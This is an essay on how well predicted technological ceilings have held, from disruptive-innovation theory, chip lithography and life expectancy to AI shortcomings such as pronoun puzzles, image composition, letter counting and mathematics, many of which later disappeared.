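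Christensen answered angrily, though he agreed that people overused the word "disruption". He said that he had neither launched nor managed the fund. Raynor gave a longer defence in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*. He argued that any definition of business success is arbitrary, because every firm fails eventually, and that Lepore had not shown that a different threshold would change the findings. On steel, he compared the revenues of US Steel and the minimill firm Nucor. In 1966 US Steel took in $4.4 billion and Nucor $21 million. By 2012 US Steel took in $19.3 billion and Nucor $19.4 billion.

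Raynor isn't neutral, since he wrote one of the books under attack, but the steel figures are good evidence against the claim that US Steel had not been overtaken. They don't show how often inferior technologies overtake better ones, because Nucor is discussed only because it succeeded. Almost all of this dispute is also about which companies came out ahead, not which technologies did. The 3.5-inch drive improved enough to replace a larger one, whether established firms or newcomers sold it.

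### The theory's own predictions

If the theory can predict which inferior products will win, its supporters should be able to name some in advance. They have tried several times, with mixed results.

In 1995 Bower and Christensen warned that disk-drive firms were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive, a pattern they called "eerily familiar". Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, wrote in to disagree, and they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had described. Marks was right. By 2015, King and Baatartogtokh report, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. The warning was wrong even though this was the industry Christensen knew best and the small drive had the same kind of advantages as its predecessors.

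In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging. But advances in X-ray tomography, and then magnetic resonance imaging, left ultrasound with specialised uses such as prenatal care. The head of imaging at a large American hospital told King and Baatartogtokh there was "no chance" of ultrasound taking over in the foreseeable future. An inferior technology can keep improving and still not catch up, because the technology it has to beat may be improving faster.

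Christensen also predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed. King recounts that Christensen later called it disruptive, but to personal computers rather than to other phones. That may be accurate, but if a forecaster can decide afterwards which product was disrupted, it is hard to see what result would count against the theory. Konno, who reviewed 149 documents on the subject, attributes part of the problem to the fact that Christensen never rigorously defined disruptive innovation.

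A start-up with a camera as thin as a credit card based its business plan on Christensen's theory. Its managers knew they couldn't compete with the large camera makers and hoped those firms would ignore the product. One of them noticed it, brought out a better version and drove the start-up from the market. Christensen co-wrote the teaching case about the start-up.

The supporters' best evidence comes from predictions they made in advance. In a 2004 book, Christensen and two co-authors made predictions about six industries, and Christensen and colleagues later judged that events had matched four of them. This is a modest success, because someone tossing a coin for each industry would get at least four right about 34% of the time, and the people who made the predictions also judged them.

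Raynor's tests were more careful. Without knowing the outcomes, he and his colleagues predicted which of 48 ventures started by the chip maker Intel would survive. Under their rule, a venture with a sustaining product would survive if Intel was already established in that market, and one with a disruptive product would survive if Intel had set up an independent unit to run it. They expected the rest to fail. The rule did better than chance by a statistically significant margin.

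He then gave business students at three universities disguised versions of six of the business plans and asked which ventures had survived. After learning the basics of the theory, the students judged six more, and their predictions improved significantly.

These results suggest that the theory contains some real information about companies. But only about 5 of the 48 Intel ventures (roughly 10%) survived, so the rule's success depends on a handful of cases from one firm. A forecaster who always predicted failure would have been right about 90% of the time. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the student experiment was small and that survival is a crude stand-in for disruption. A business's survival also depends on much besides whether its technology improved.

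### What follows from "it is bad now"

A new technology's poor performance is weak evidence that it will stay behind. In the markets that Sood and Tellis studied, about two in three technologies that started out worse stayed behind. Starting out worse is a decent simple predictor, but it is not nearly reliable enough to rule a technology out, and the exceptions included some of the most important technologies.

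Poor early performance is not evidence in a technology's favour either. Enthusiasts often defend a new product by pointing out that some famous success was also bad at first. Such an example shows that a product can succeed after a bad start, but it doesn't make the new product more likely to succeed, because the failures were bad at first too.

The one-in-three figure describes whole technologies competing on one main measure, so it doesn't apply directly to a particular fault in an AI system. A technology can win its market while still having a fault. Incandescent lamps outsold their rivals for decades after the rivals had passed them in performance. Language models could likewise replace older ways of working while still making false statements, if their users care more about price and speed than accuracy.

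## How can a real ceiling be told from a mistaken one?

Engineers who think a technology has reached its limit can often support this with a calculation. Some of these calculations turned out to be badly wrong, though at the time they looked as rigorous as the ones that turned out to be right. One well-documented mistake was about the machines that print patterns on computer chips.

### The predicted end of optical lithography

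To print a chip, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and projects light onto it through a patterned mask. Finer patterns allow faster chips with more transistors. From 1977, industry experts confidently predicted that this method, optical lithography, was near its limit and that X-rays or electron beams would soon replace it. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) uses interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to explain why this didn't happen.

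The experts relied on a standard result in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Resolution here is the size of the smallest image the machine can focus, so lower is better. Numerical aperture measures the lens's size, and *k*₁ covers most other factors, including the resist's chemistry.

Around 1977, experts took *k*₁ to be 1.0 and thought the aperture could not go much above 0.167. They also doubted that the machines could use light with a wavelength much shorter than 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). These assumptions gave a limit of 1.0 × 0.24 ÷ 0.167, or about 1.44 micrometres.

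They had two reasons for the figure of 0.167. The machines of the time focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to build those with a larger aperture. A larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus, which is how far the wafer's surface can be out of position before the image blurs. Depth of focus equals 0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture², and chip makers wanted it to be at least three times the resolution. With *k*₁ at 1.0, that means

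0.5 × wavelength ÷ aperture² ≥ 3 × wavelength ÷ aperture

which simplifies to aperture ≤ 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so changing the light would not help. This looks like pure optics, but the 3 was only the margin of error that chip makers needed at the time.

### Which assumptions gave way

Machines with refractive lenses, which can have larger apertures than mirrors, came onto the market in 1978. Nikon and Canon then made several breakthroughs in lens design. Chip makers improved their process control until the leading ones could work with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allowed apertures of up to 0.50. Better resists and tighter control also reduced *k*₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research.

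The table applies the Rayleigh formula to each set of assumptions. The last row describes the machines of about 2008, as reported in *FAB Expectations*, an article from SPIE, the international society for optics. The aperture in that row is typical of that generation.

| Assumptions | *k*₁ | Wavelength (µm) | Aperture | Finest feature (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' limit, about 1977 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
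| With larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| With better factory processes too | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| With the best research processes | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Machines of about 2008 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 1.3 | 0.037 |

The limit in the last row is about 39 times finer than the one from 1977. Larger apertures account for a factor of 7.8 and the lower *k*₁ for a factor of 4. Shorter wavelengths account for a factor of only 1.24, although experts had expected progress to come from them.

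The physics was right throughout, but the inputs were wrong. Henderson suggests that people in the industry had used the same numbers for so long that they mistook current performance for an absolute limit.

Engineers kept predicting the end of optical lithography. According to SPIE, lithographers joke that it is always seven years away. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore wrote that he could see no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but argued that this time the problem lay in the materials.

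Some of the limits were real. In air, the aperture can't exceed 1, and *k*₁ can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Engineers got around the first limit by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and around the second by splitting a pattern across two or more masks and printing them in turn. *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, by Flagello at Nikon, reported that by 2016 factories were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength of the light, and that nobody had predicted this.

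Around 2019, chip makers switched to extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 0.0135 micrometres, for their finest layers. They still print many other layers with the older machines. The experts of 1977 had expected a replacement by the end of the 1980s, about 30 years too early.

### S-curves

In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the management consultant Richard Foster popularised the idea that a technology's performance, plotted against the effort spent on it, follows an S-shaped curve. On this curve, progress is slow while researchers learn the basics, speeds up once they know what works, and slows again near a physical limit.

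In *Technology Dynamics*, a lecture at MIT, Murray (2008) gives an example of a real ceiling from the production of phthalic anhydride, a chemical used to make soft plastics. Chemists used to produce it from naphthalene. About 100 person-years of research between 1940 and 1958 steadily improved the yield, but another 70 person-years up to 1972 achieved little. A chemist could have calculated this ceiling in advance. Naphthalene has ten carbon atoms and phthalic anhydride has eight, so the process always wastes two, and a pound of naphthalene can't produce more than about 1.2 pounds of the product. A pound of orthoxylene, which has eight carbon atoms, can produce 1.4 pounds.

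The S-curve is much less useful when nobody can calculate the ceiling. A common formula for it, for a technology whose performance starts at 1, is

performance = *L* ÷ (1 + (*L* − 1)*e*^(−*kt*))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the growth rate and *t* is time. Suppose that two technologies have the same *k*, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. When growth without any ceiling would have taken them to 5, they are at 4.8 and 5.0, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. When it would have taken them to 50, they are at 34 and 48. The difference is now obvious, but the first technology is already a third of the way to its limit.

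A visible slowdown doesn't show whether a ceiling is real, either. By 1994 the curve for optical lithography had flattened as Foster's account predicts, and experts expected a replacement within three or four years. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis looked for single S-curves in the records of 14 technologies from four markets, but found instead that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped.

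*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) later compared ways of forecasting 25 technologies. A model of sudden steps separated by waits of varying length made better predictions than traditional smooth curves, including S-curves. A flat stretch may therefore be a ceiling or a wait, and the graph alone can't show which. Murray tells students that the S-curve is good for prompting questions but is "not a magic forecasting tool".

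### Life expectancy

Experts on human mortality have also set limits that people soon passed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach "in the light of present knowledge", and calculated that life expectancy could never exceed 64.75 years. American life expectancy was then about 57. Dublin had no figures for New Zealand, where the life expectancy of non-Māori women had already reached 65.93 years in 1921.

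*Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) collected limits that experts had proposed for life expectancy. Those published between 1928 and 1990 had lasted five years on average before some population passed them. The paper also plotted female life expectancy in whichever country held the record each year. The record rose in nearly a straight line, by about three months a year, from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan.

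Some of the limits were poorly justified. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* describes a 1975 calculation based on the fact that ages at death vary less as life expectancy rises. If that relationship continued in a straight line, the variation would reach zero at a female life expectancy of 85.6 years, but nothing in biology requires it to continue that way.

*In Search of Methuselah* (Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel, 1990) made a better argument. It calculated that death rates would have to fall by 55% at every age for life expectancy at birth to reach 85, and judged that life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed that age. It also said that remaining life expectancy at age 50 would not exceed 35 years without major breakthroughs in controlling ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

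Oeppen and Vaupel concluded that forecasters should extend the linear trend in record life expectancy, which would reach 100 in about six decades. In 2010, Vaupel wrote in *Biodemography of human ageing* that if progress continued at its past pace, most children born since 2000 in long-lived countries would live to 100.

Since then, the record has risen more slowly than the trend line. At three months a year, it would have risen by almost six years between 2001 and 2025, to between 90 and 91. Japanese women, still first in the world, gained about two and a half years over that period. Their life expectancy was 87.33 in 2025, according to News On Japan's *Japan Life Expectancy Rises for Both Men and Women*. Japanese men were at 81.35, so the average for both sexes in Japan is still slightly below the 85 years that Olshansky and colleagues thought would be very hard to exceed.

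Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Between 1900 and 1938, each year's newborns in the leading country could expect to live 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, all six forecasting methods gave gains that were 37% to 52% smaller. None of those birth years is forecast to reach an average lifespan of 100.

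Part of this slowdown came from child mortality. Saving children's lives used to add a great deal to life expectancy, but child death rates are now very low and can't fall below zero. In Switzerland, which often had the highest life expectancy, people under 20 accounted for 70% of the slowdown, and the data for that age group are observed rather than forecast. The straight line combined several sources of progress, and one of them has nearly run out. Even when Andrade and colleagues assumed that future death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the gains were well below the historical rate.

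The rest of the slowdown looks less like a biological limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. In the average region, the yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 72 days in the 1990s to 40 in the 2010s for women, and from 101 to 65 for men. If people were reaching the maximum, gains should have slowed most in the regions with the highest life expectancy. Instead, the yearly gain in record life expectancy fell only from 56 days to 48 for women, and rose from 64 to 96 for men. The sharpest slowdown was in regions that were already behind.

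Olshansky still expects a limit. TIME reports that he thinks clean water, vaccines and better treatment are close to their full effect, and that going much further will require slowing ageing itself. He may be right about that, but his case for a ceiling depends on nobody finding a way to do it.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made a similar mistake about solar power. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA's main scenario had it growing to 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024, roughly eight times the scenario's figure for 2030.

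In edition after edition over the following decade, the agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. The IEA says its scenarios show what would happen under particular government policies and are not forecasts. This is a fair defence of the method, but many readers used the numbers as forecasts anyway. The assumptions about policy and cost were wrong. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a market, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, and the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% in ten years. No physical law prevented this growth, since the sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times more energy than people use.

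### Ceilings that held

Processor clock speeds rose 115-fold, from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Intel had talked of reaching 10 gigahertz, but it cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004. Two decades later, its fastest desktop processor reached only 6.2 gigahertz, in short bursts.

The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. For decades, when engineers shrank transistors by a factor of *s*, they could divide capacitance and voltage by *s* and multiply frequency by *s*. Each transistor then used 1/*s*² as much power, and *s*² times as many fitted in the same area, so the heat per square centimetre stayed the same.

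In the early 2000s engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much, because a transistor that switches on at a very low voltage also leaks current when it is off. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of extra switching voltage to cut the leakage tenfold, and no improvement in manufacturing can lower that minimum. With the voltage fixed, each transistor's power stays the same as it shrinks, so the heat per square centimetre rises by *s*². It doubles in a typical generation, where *s* is 1.4.

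Enthusiasts have run processors at over 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, so the limit on clock speed depends on how much cooling a customer will pay for. Chip makers instead put many processors on one chip. Clock speeds stalled, but each chip could do more and more computation, and developers now train language models on chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

Batteries limited electric cars for almost a century. Around 1900, electric cars competed on fairly equal terms with petrol and steam cars in American cities. But a kilogram of petrol held several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of lead-acid battery, so petrol kept a large advantage even in a wasteful engine. Thomas Edison spent years developing a nickel-iron battery, but it was not good enough to change the outcome. In 1996, General Motors launched the EV1, an electric car with more than 500 kilograms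 of lead-acid batteries and a range of under 100 miles.

The chemical reaction in a lead-acid battery can release at most about 170 watt-hours per kilogram, and real batteries store only a fraction of that. Good lithium-ion cells now store more than 250. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and for most of the next two decades people buying camcorders, phones and laptops paid for their improvement, until they were cheap enough for cars. A sceptic in 1910 would have been right to say that lead-acid batteries would never power a long-distance car but wrong to say the same of all batteries, though it took about a hundred years to show this.

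Supersonic passenger flight was technically possible but never became common. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only Air France and British Airways bought it, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which add drag and reach the ground as a loud boom. Concorde used roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Engineers can soften the boom and reduce the drag, but they can't remove the shock waves.

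### What separates the two groups

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often predicted ceilings hold. They do suggest what to look for.

A predicted limit is more credible if a physical law alone fixes it. Having a physical law behind the prediction doesn't prove much by itself, since the lithography experts had one. One can check by writing out the calculation and asking where each number came from. In 1977 the 3 in the depth-of-focus calculation came from what chip makers were used to, and *k*₁ came from their existing resists and processes. Dublin's death rates came from the medicine of the 1920s. Inputs like these describe things that people are already working to improve, whereas research can't change the number of carbon atoms in naphthalene.

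Even a limit set by a physical law usually applies to one method, and people may reach the same goal by another. Chip makers had multiple exposures and multiple processors. Car makers eventually had lithium batteries, but battery makers needed that different chemistry before they had a useful design to build on, and for most of the twentieth century nobody had one to sell. Supersonic flight had no such alternative, because any aircraft moving through air at that speed makes shock waves. It helps to state the goal before judging the ceiling, since chip makers hit a limit on clock speed in 2004 but could still increase the computation per chip.

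An alternative also needs someone to pay for it. Chip sales were growing so quickly that the industry could afford machines whose price, by Moore's account, rose from about $12,000 in 1968 to a projected $12 million in the late 1990s. Moore expected money rather than physics to set the pace of progress in chips. Solar power had subsidies, and lithium-ion batteries had the electronics market. Concorde had two airlines and a small number of wealthy passengers, which was not enough to fund a successor.

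Henderson points out that predictions of a ceiling can be self-fulfilling, because firms that believe them invest elsewhere. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. X-ray machines were first designed to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but optical machines improved so much that by 1994 X-ray machines had to reach 0.1 micrometres to compete. If lens makers had believed the forecasts and stopped work in 1980, X-rays might have taken over on schedule, and historians could have cited the Rayleigh formula as the reason.

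## Which weaknesses of AI systems disappeared, and what removed them?

Several of the best-known failures of AI systems on easy tasks have disappeared. Larger-scale training removed some of them, and better prompts, a new way of training, or software around the model removed others. Critics had often taken such failures as signs that the systems lacked something deeper, such as common sense or any grasp of how objects behave.

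### Pronoun puzzles

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader sees at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test of machine intelligence. He called them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the first example. The test gives a program one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a trick such as always picking the nearest noun is right only half the time.

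In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern called the test "Google-proof". They argued that a large collection of English text would probably not help much, and that a system would have to work out what was going on in the sentence to do better than guessing.

For several years the results supported them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the schemas themselves, 57.1%, to 2018. Scores then rose very quickly, with one system reaching 72.5% in May 2019 and another 90.1% that November. People score around 95%. Bowman reports that on a later version of the test, the 2018 model BERT scored slightly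 below chance and its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

The successful systems were language models trained first on large amounts of text, which helped a great deal, and then on similar puzzles. The wording of the question also mattered. One benchmark asked whether a second sentence followed from the first, and Kocijan and colleagues note that the same puzzles were much easier when posed as a choice between two nouns.

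Of the 273 puzzles in the standard set, 37 were flawed because word association could solve them. For example, roofs are often "repaired" and fallen trees are not. But these flaws can't explain the result. A score of 90.1% is 246 correct answers, and even if those included all 37 flawed puzzles, the system got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

Davis and Morgenstern, who helped design the test, later joined others in declaring it defeated. They accept that machines can now solve the puzzles, but not that this demonstrates common sense. They write that they were wrong to assume machines must solve a problem the way people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task. The failure at pronouns was temporary, and it was also a poor measure of common sense.

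### Questions that broke GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly. One prompt described someone putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

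That August, Marcus and Davis tested the next model, GPT-3, and published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. In one example, someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker dies. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* is their full list of 157 tests, most of them questions asked at two different settings. They graded 45% of the answers as successes, 45% as failures and 10% as flawed.

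The blogger Scott Alexander retested both lists on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reports that the newer version correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marked them, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts the earlier version of GPT-3 had failed. Alexander concluded that each weakness Marcus named tended to disappear within a year or two.

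Marcus and Davis then reran their whole list. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. The answers were less bizarre, but some had got worse. When asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

The two results differ because Alexander retried only questions that the older model got wrong, so he could see improvement but not deterioration. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, someone who retries only its failures will find about half of them "fixed", even though the model hasn't changed.

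GPT-4 left much less room for this doubt. In March 2023 it correctly answered all 15 questions Alexander had quoted, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

Part of the original weakness came from the prompts. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 continued a piece of text in any plausible way, and a plausible continuation needn't be a correct answer. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes a prompt that presented similar questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly", and GPT-3 handled them well. Post-training later made this trick unnecessary by teaching models to treat a prompt as a question to answer. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about GPT-4 for outsiders to say how much of the rest of the improvement came from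 size.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* in January 2022. He said the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He also gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. He believed that no text says this because it is too obvious to write down, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

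By the following year chatbots were answering the question correctly. GPT-4 could also handle less familiar arrangements. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces GPT-4's plan for stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, with the book flat at the bottom. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but people often write about trays, carts and ships and what happens to the things on them. A model can learn a regularity from many such cases without reading a sentence that states it. His wider argument, about machines that must act in the physical world, doesn't depend on the table example.

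### Pictures with several parts

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in 2022, often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Compositionality is the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts, and Marcus, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, calls it his touchstone for AI.

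Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems within months. A reader called Vitor thought that truly solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100. The best model available on June 1, 2025 would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if it produced a picture correct in every detail for at least three of the prompts. One prompt was for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and another was for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder.

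| Date | Model | Prompts correct, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander first claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4, depending on the judge |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

Alexander declared victory early, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, counting the prompts with the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the llama had no clear bell on its tail and the "red" basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim.

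In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90%, but they were wrong. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, found that the models still failed to draw bells on tails, foxes in lipstick and keys in mouths. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's next model four out of five, although Alexander would have given it three.

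Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first attempt, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern Branwen, ruled that Alexander had won the bet. In hindsight, Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had gotten some pictures right by coincidence.

Image generators improved mostly because they got better at handling language, much as Alexander had guessed. DALL-E 2 compressed each prompt into a summary that kept the objects but lost much of the information about who was doing what to whom. The captions people write for web pictures rarely describe these relations either, so OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on long, detailed captions written by another model. In GPT-4o, the network that reads the prompt also produces the picture.

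In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet on its terms, but not that compositionality was solved. Alexander himself found a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, which asked for a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder. Image models have since improved a lot. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican on a bicycle, with a police car in pursuit. The remaining mistakes were odd details, such as the astronaut's gripping toes.

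### Counting letters

Models miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" because they receive text as numbers instead of letters. GPT-4's software splits the word into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" and passes the network a number for each. The numbers don't show which letters a token contains, so the model has to learn that from other text, such as spelling lists and rhymes, and it does so imperfectly.

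A model can get around its difficulty counting the letters in a word by first writing them out one at a time, so that each letter gets its own token. Models trained to reason before answering often do this without being told to. Running a short program also works. Neither method changes how the model receives the word, so the weakness can return when a product answers without these extra steps.

Developers could remove the cause by giving every character its own token. English text would then need roughly four times as many tokens and much more computation to process, which is a lot to add for better spelling. Tokens also don't explain every error of this kind. In an exchange quoted under *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, GPT-4 misidentified the third word of a sentence, even though spaces clearly separate words.

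### Mathematics from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that the model added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, and five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model hadn't simply memorised the sums.

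School and competition math problems looked much further from being solved. In 2021 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, or adjustable weights, to reach 40%. GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². Google's Minerva scored 50% in June 2022, much sooner than forecasters had expected, with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters.

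The calculation had varied only model size. Google also trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical web pages and papers, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. That last step alone raised its score from about 34% to 50%. Writing out the reasoning had already helped a lot on easier problems. In their 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei, Wang and colleagues raised the score of Google's PaLM model on primary-school word problems from 18% to 57% by giving it eight worked examples, without changing its weights.

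The next jump came from training by reward. GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length, averaged 74%. DeepSeek, which published more about its method, trained R1-Zero without human solutions to imitate, using only a program that checked its final answers. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

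The checking matters because it lets a model learn from problems it usually gets wrong. If a model solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts, it will succeed about three times in 64 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. After training on those successes, the model might succeed on 10% of attempts, and later on 50%. Developers can repeat this over huge numbers of problems without paying anyone to mark the answers. If nobody could tell which attempts were correct, the model would learn very little from the same 64 attempts. The method also needs some initial successes, so it worked far better on models that pre-training had already made fairly capable.

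A program that checks only final answers can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts mark models' full proofs for the six problems of that year's American mathematical olympiad, hours after the contest. They reported in *Proof or Bluff?* that models which did very well on final-answer contests scored below 5%. Four months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote full proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

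In March 2025, Carlini judged the best models to be at the level of early PhD students in mathematics. By the end of 2026, AI had settled open problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. One was the Riemann Hypothesis, whose proof the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that November with proof-checking software. Such software is especially useful at this level because it checks every step, not just the final answer, and works even when no human knows the answer.

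### When larger models did worse

Researchers also found tasks on which models did worse as they grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. If this pattern had lasted, more training would have made these weaknesses worse. In 2022 a group offered prizes for examples, and McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

In one of them, called hindsight neglect, the model reads about a bet and judges whether taking it was a good decision. If a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, a player loses $89.50 on average, so taking it is a mistake even for someone who happens to win. Larger models more often judged the decision by its result. Another task was to write a famous saying with a changed ending, and larger models were more likely to give the original because they had memorised it better.

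Wei, Kim and colleagues then tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, which Google had trained with five times as much computation as any model in the original tests. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they reported that performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again, and on one it only rose. Their explanation is that many of these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models can do the one the prompt asks for. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 got every hindsight-neglect question right.

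The trend did not reverse on four of the 11 tasks in that study, so larger models don't fix every weakness. A similar pattern appeared in July 2025, when Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In one, a trivial question about counting fruit came with irrelevant mathematical details, and longer reasoning gave the model more chance to be distracted by them.

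### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people read as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* used puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

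On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also used fewer tokens for reasoning, even though they were well below their token limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

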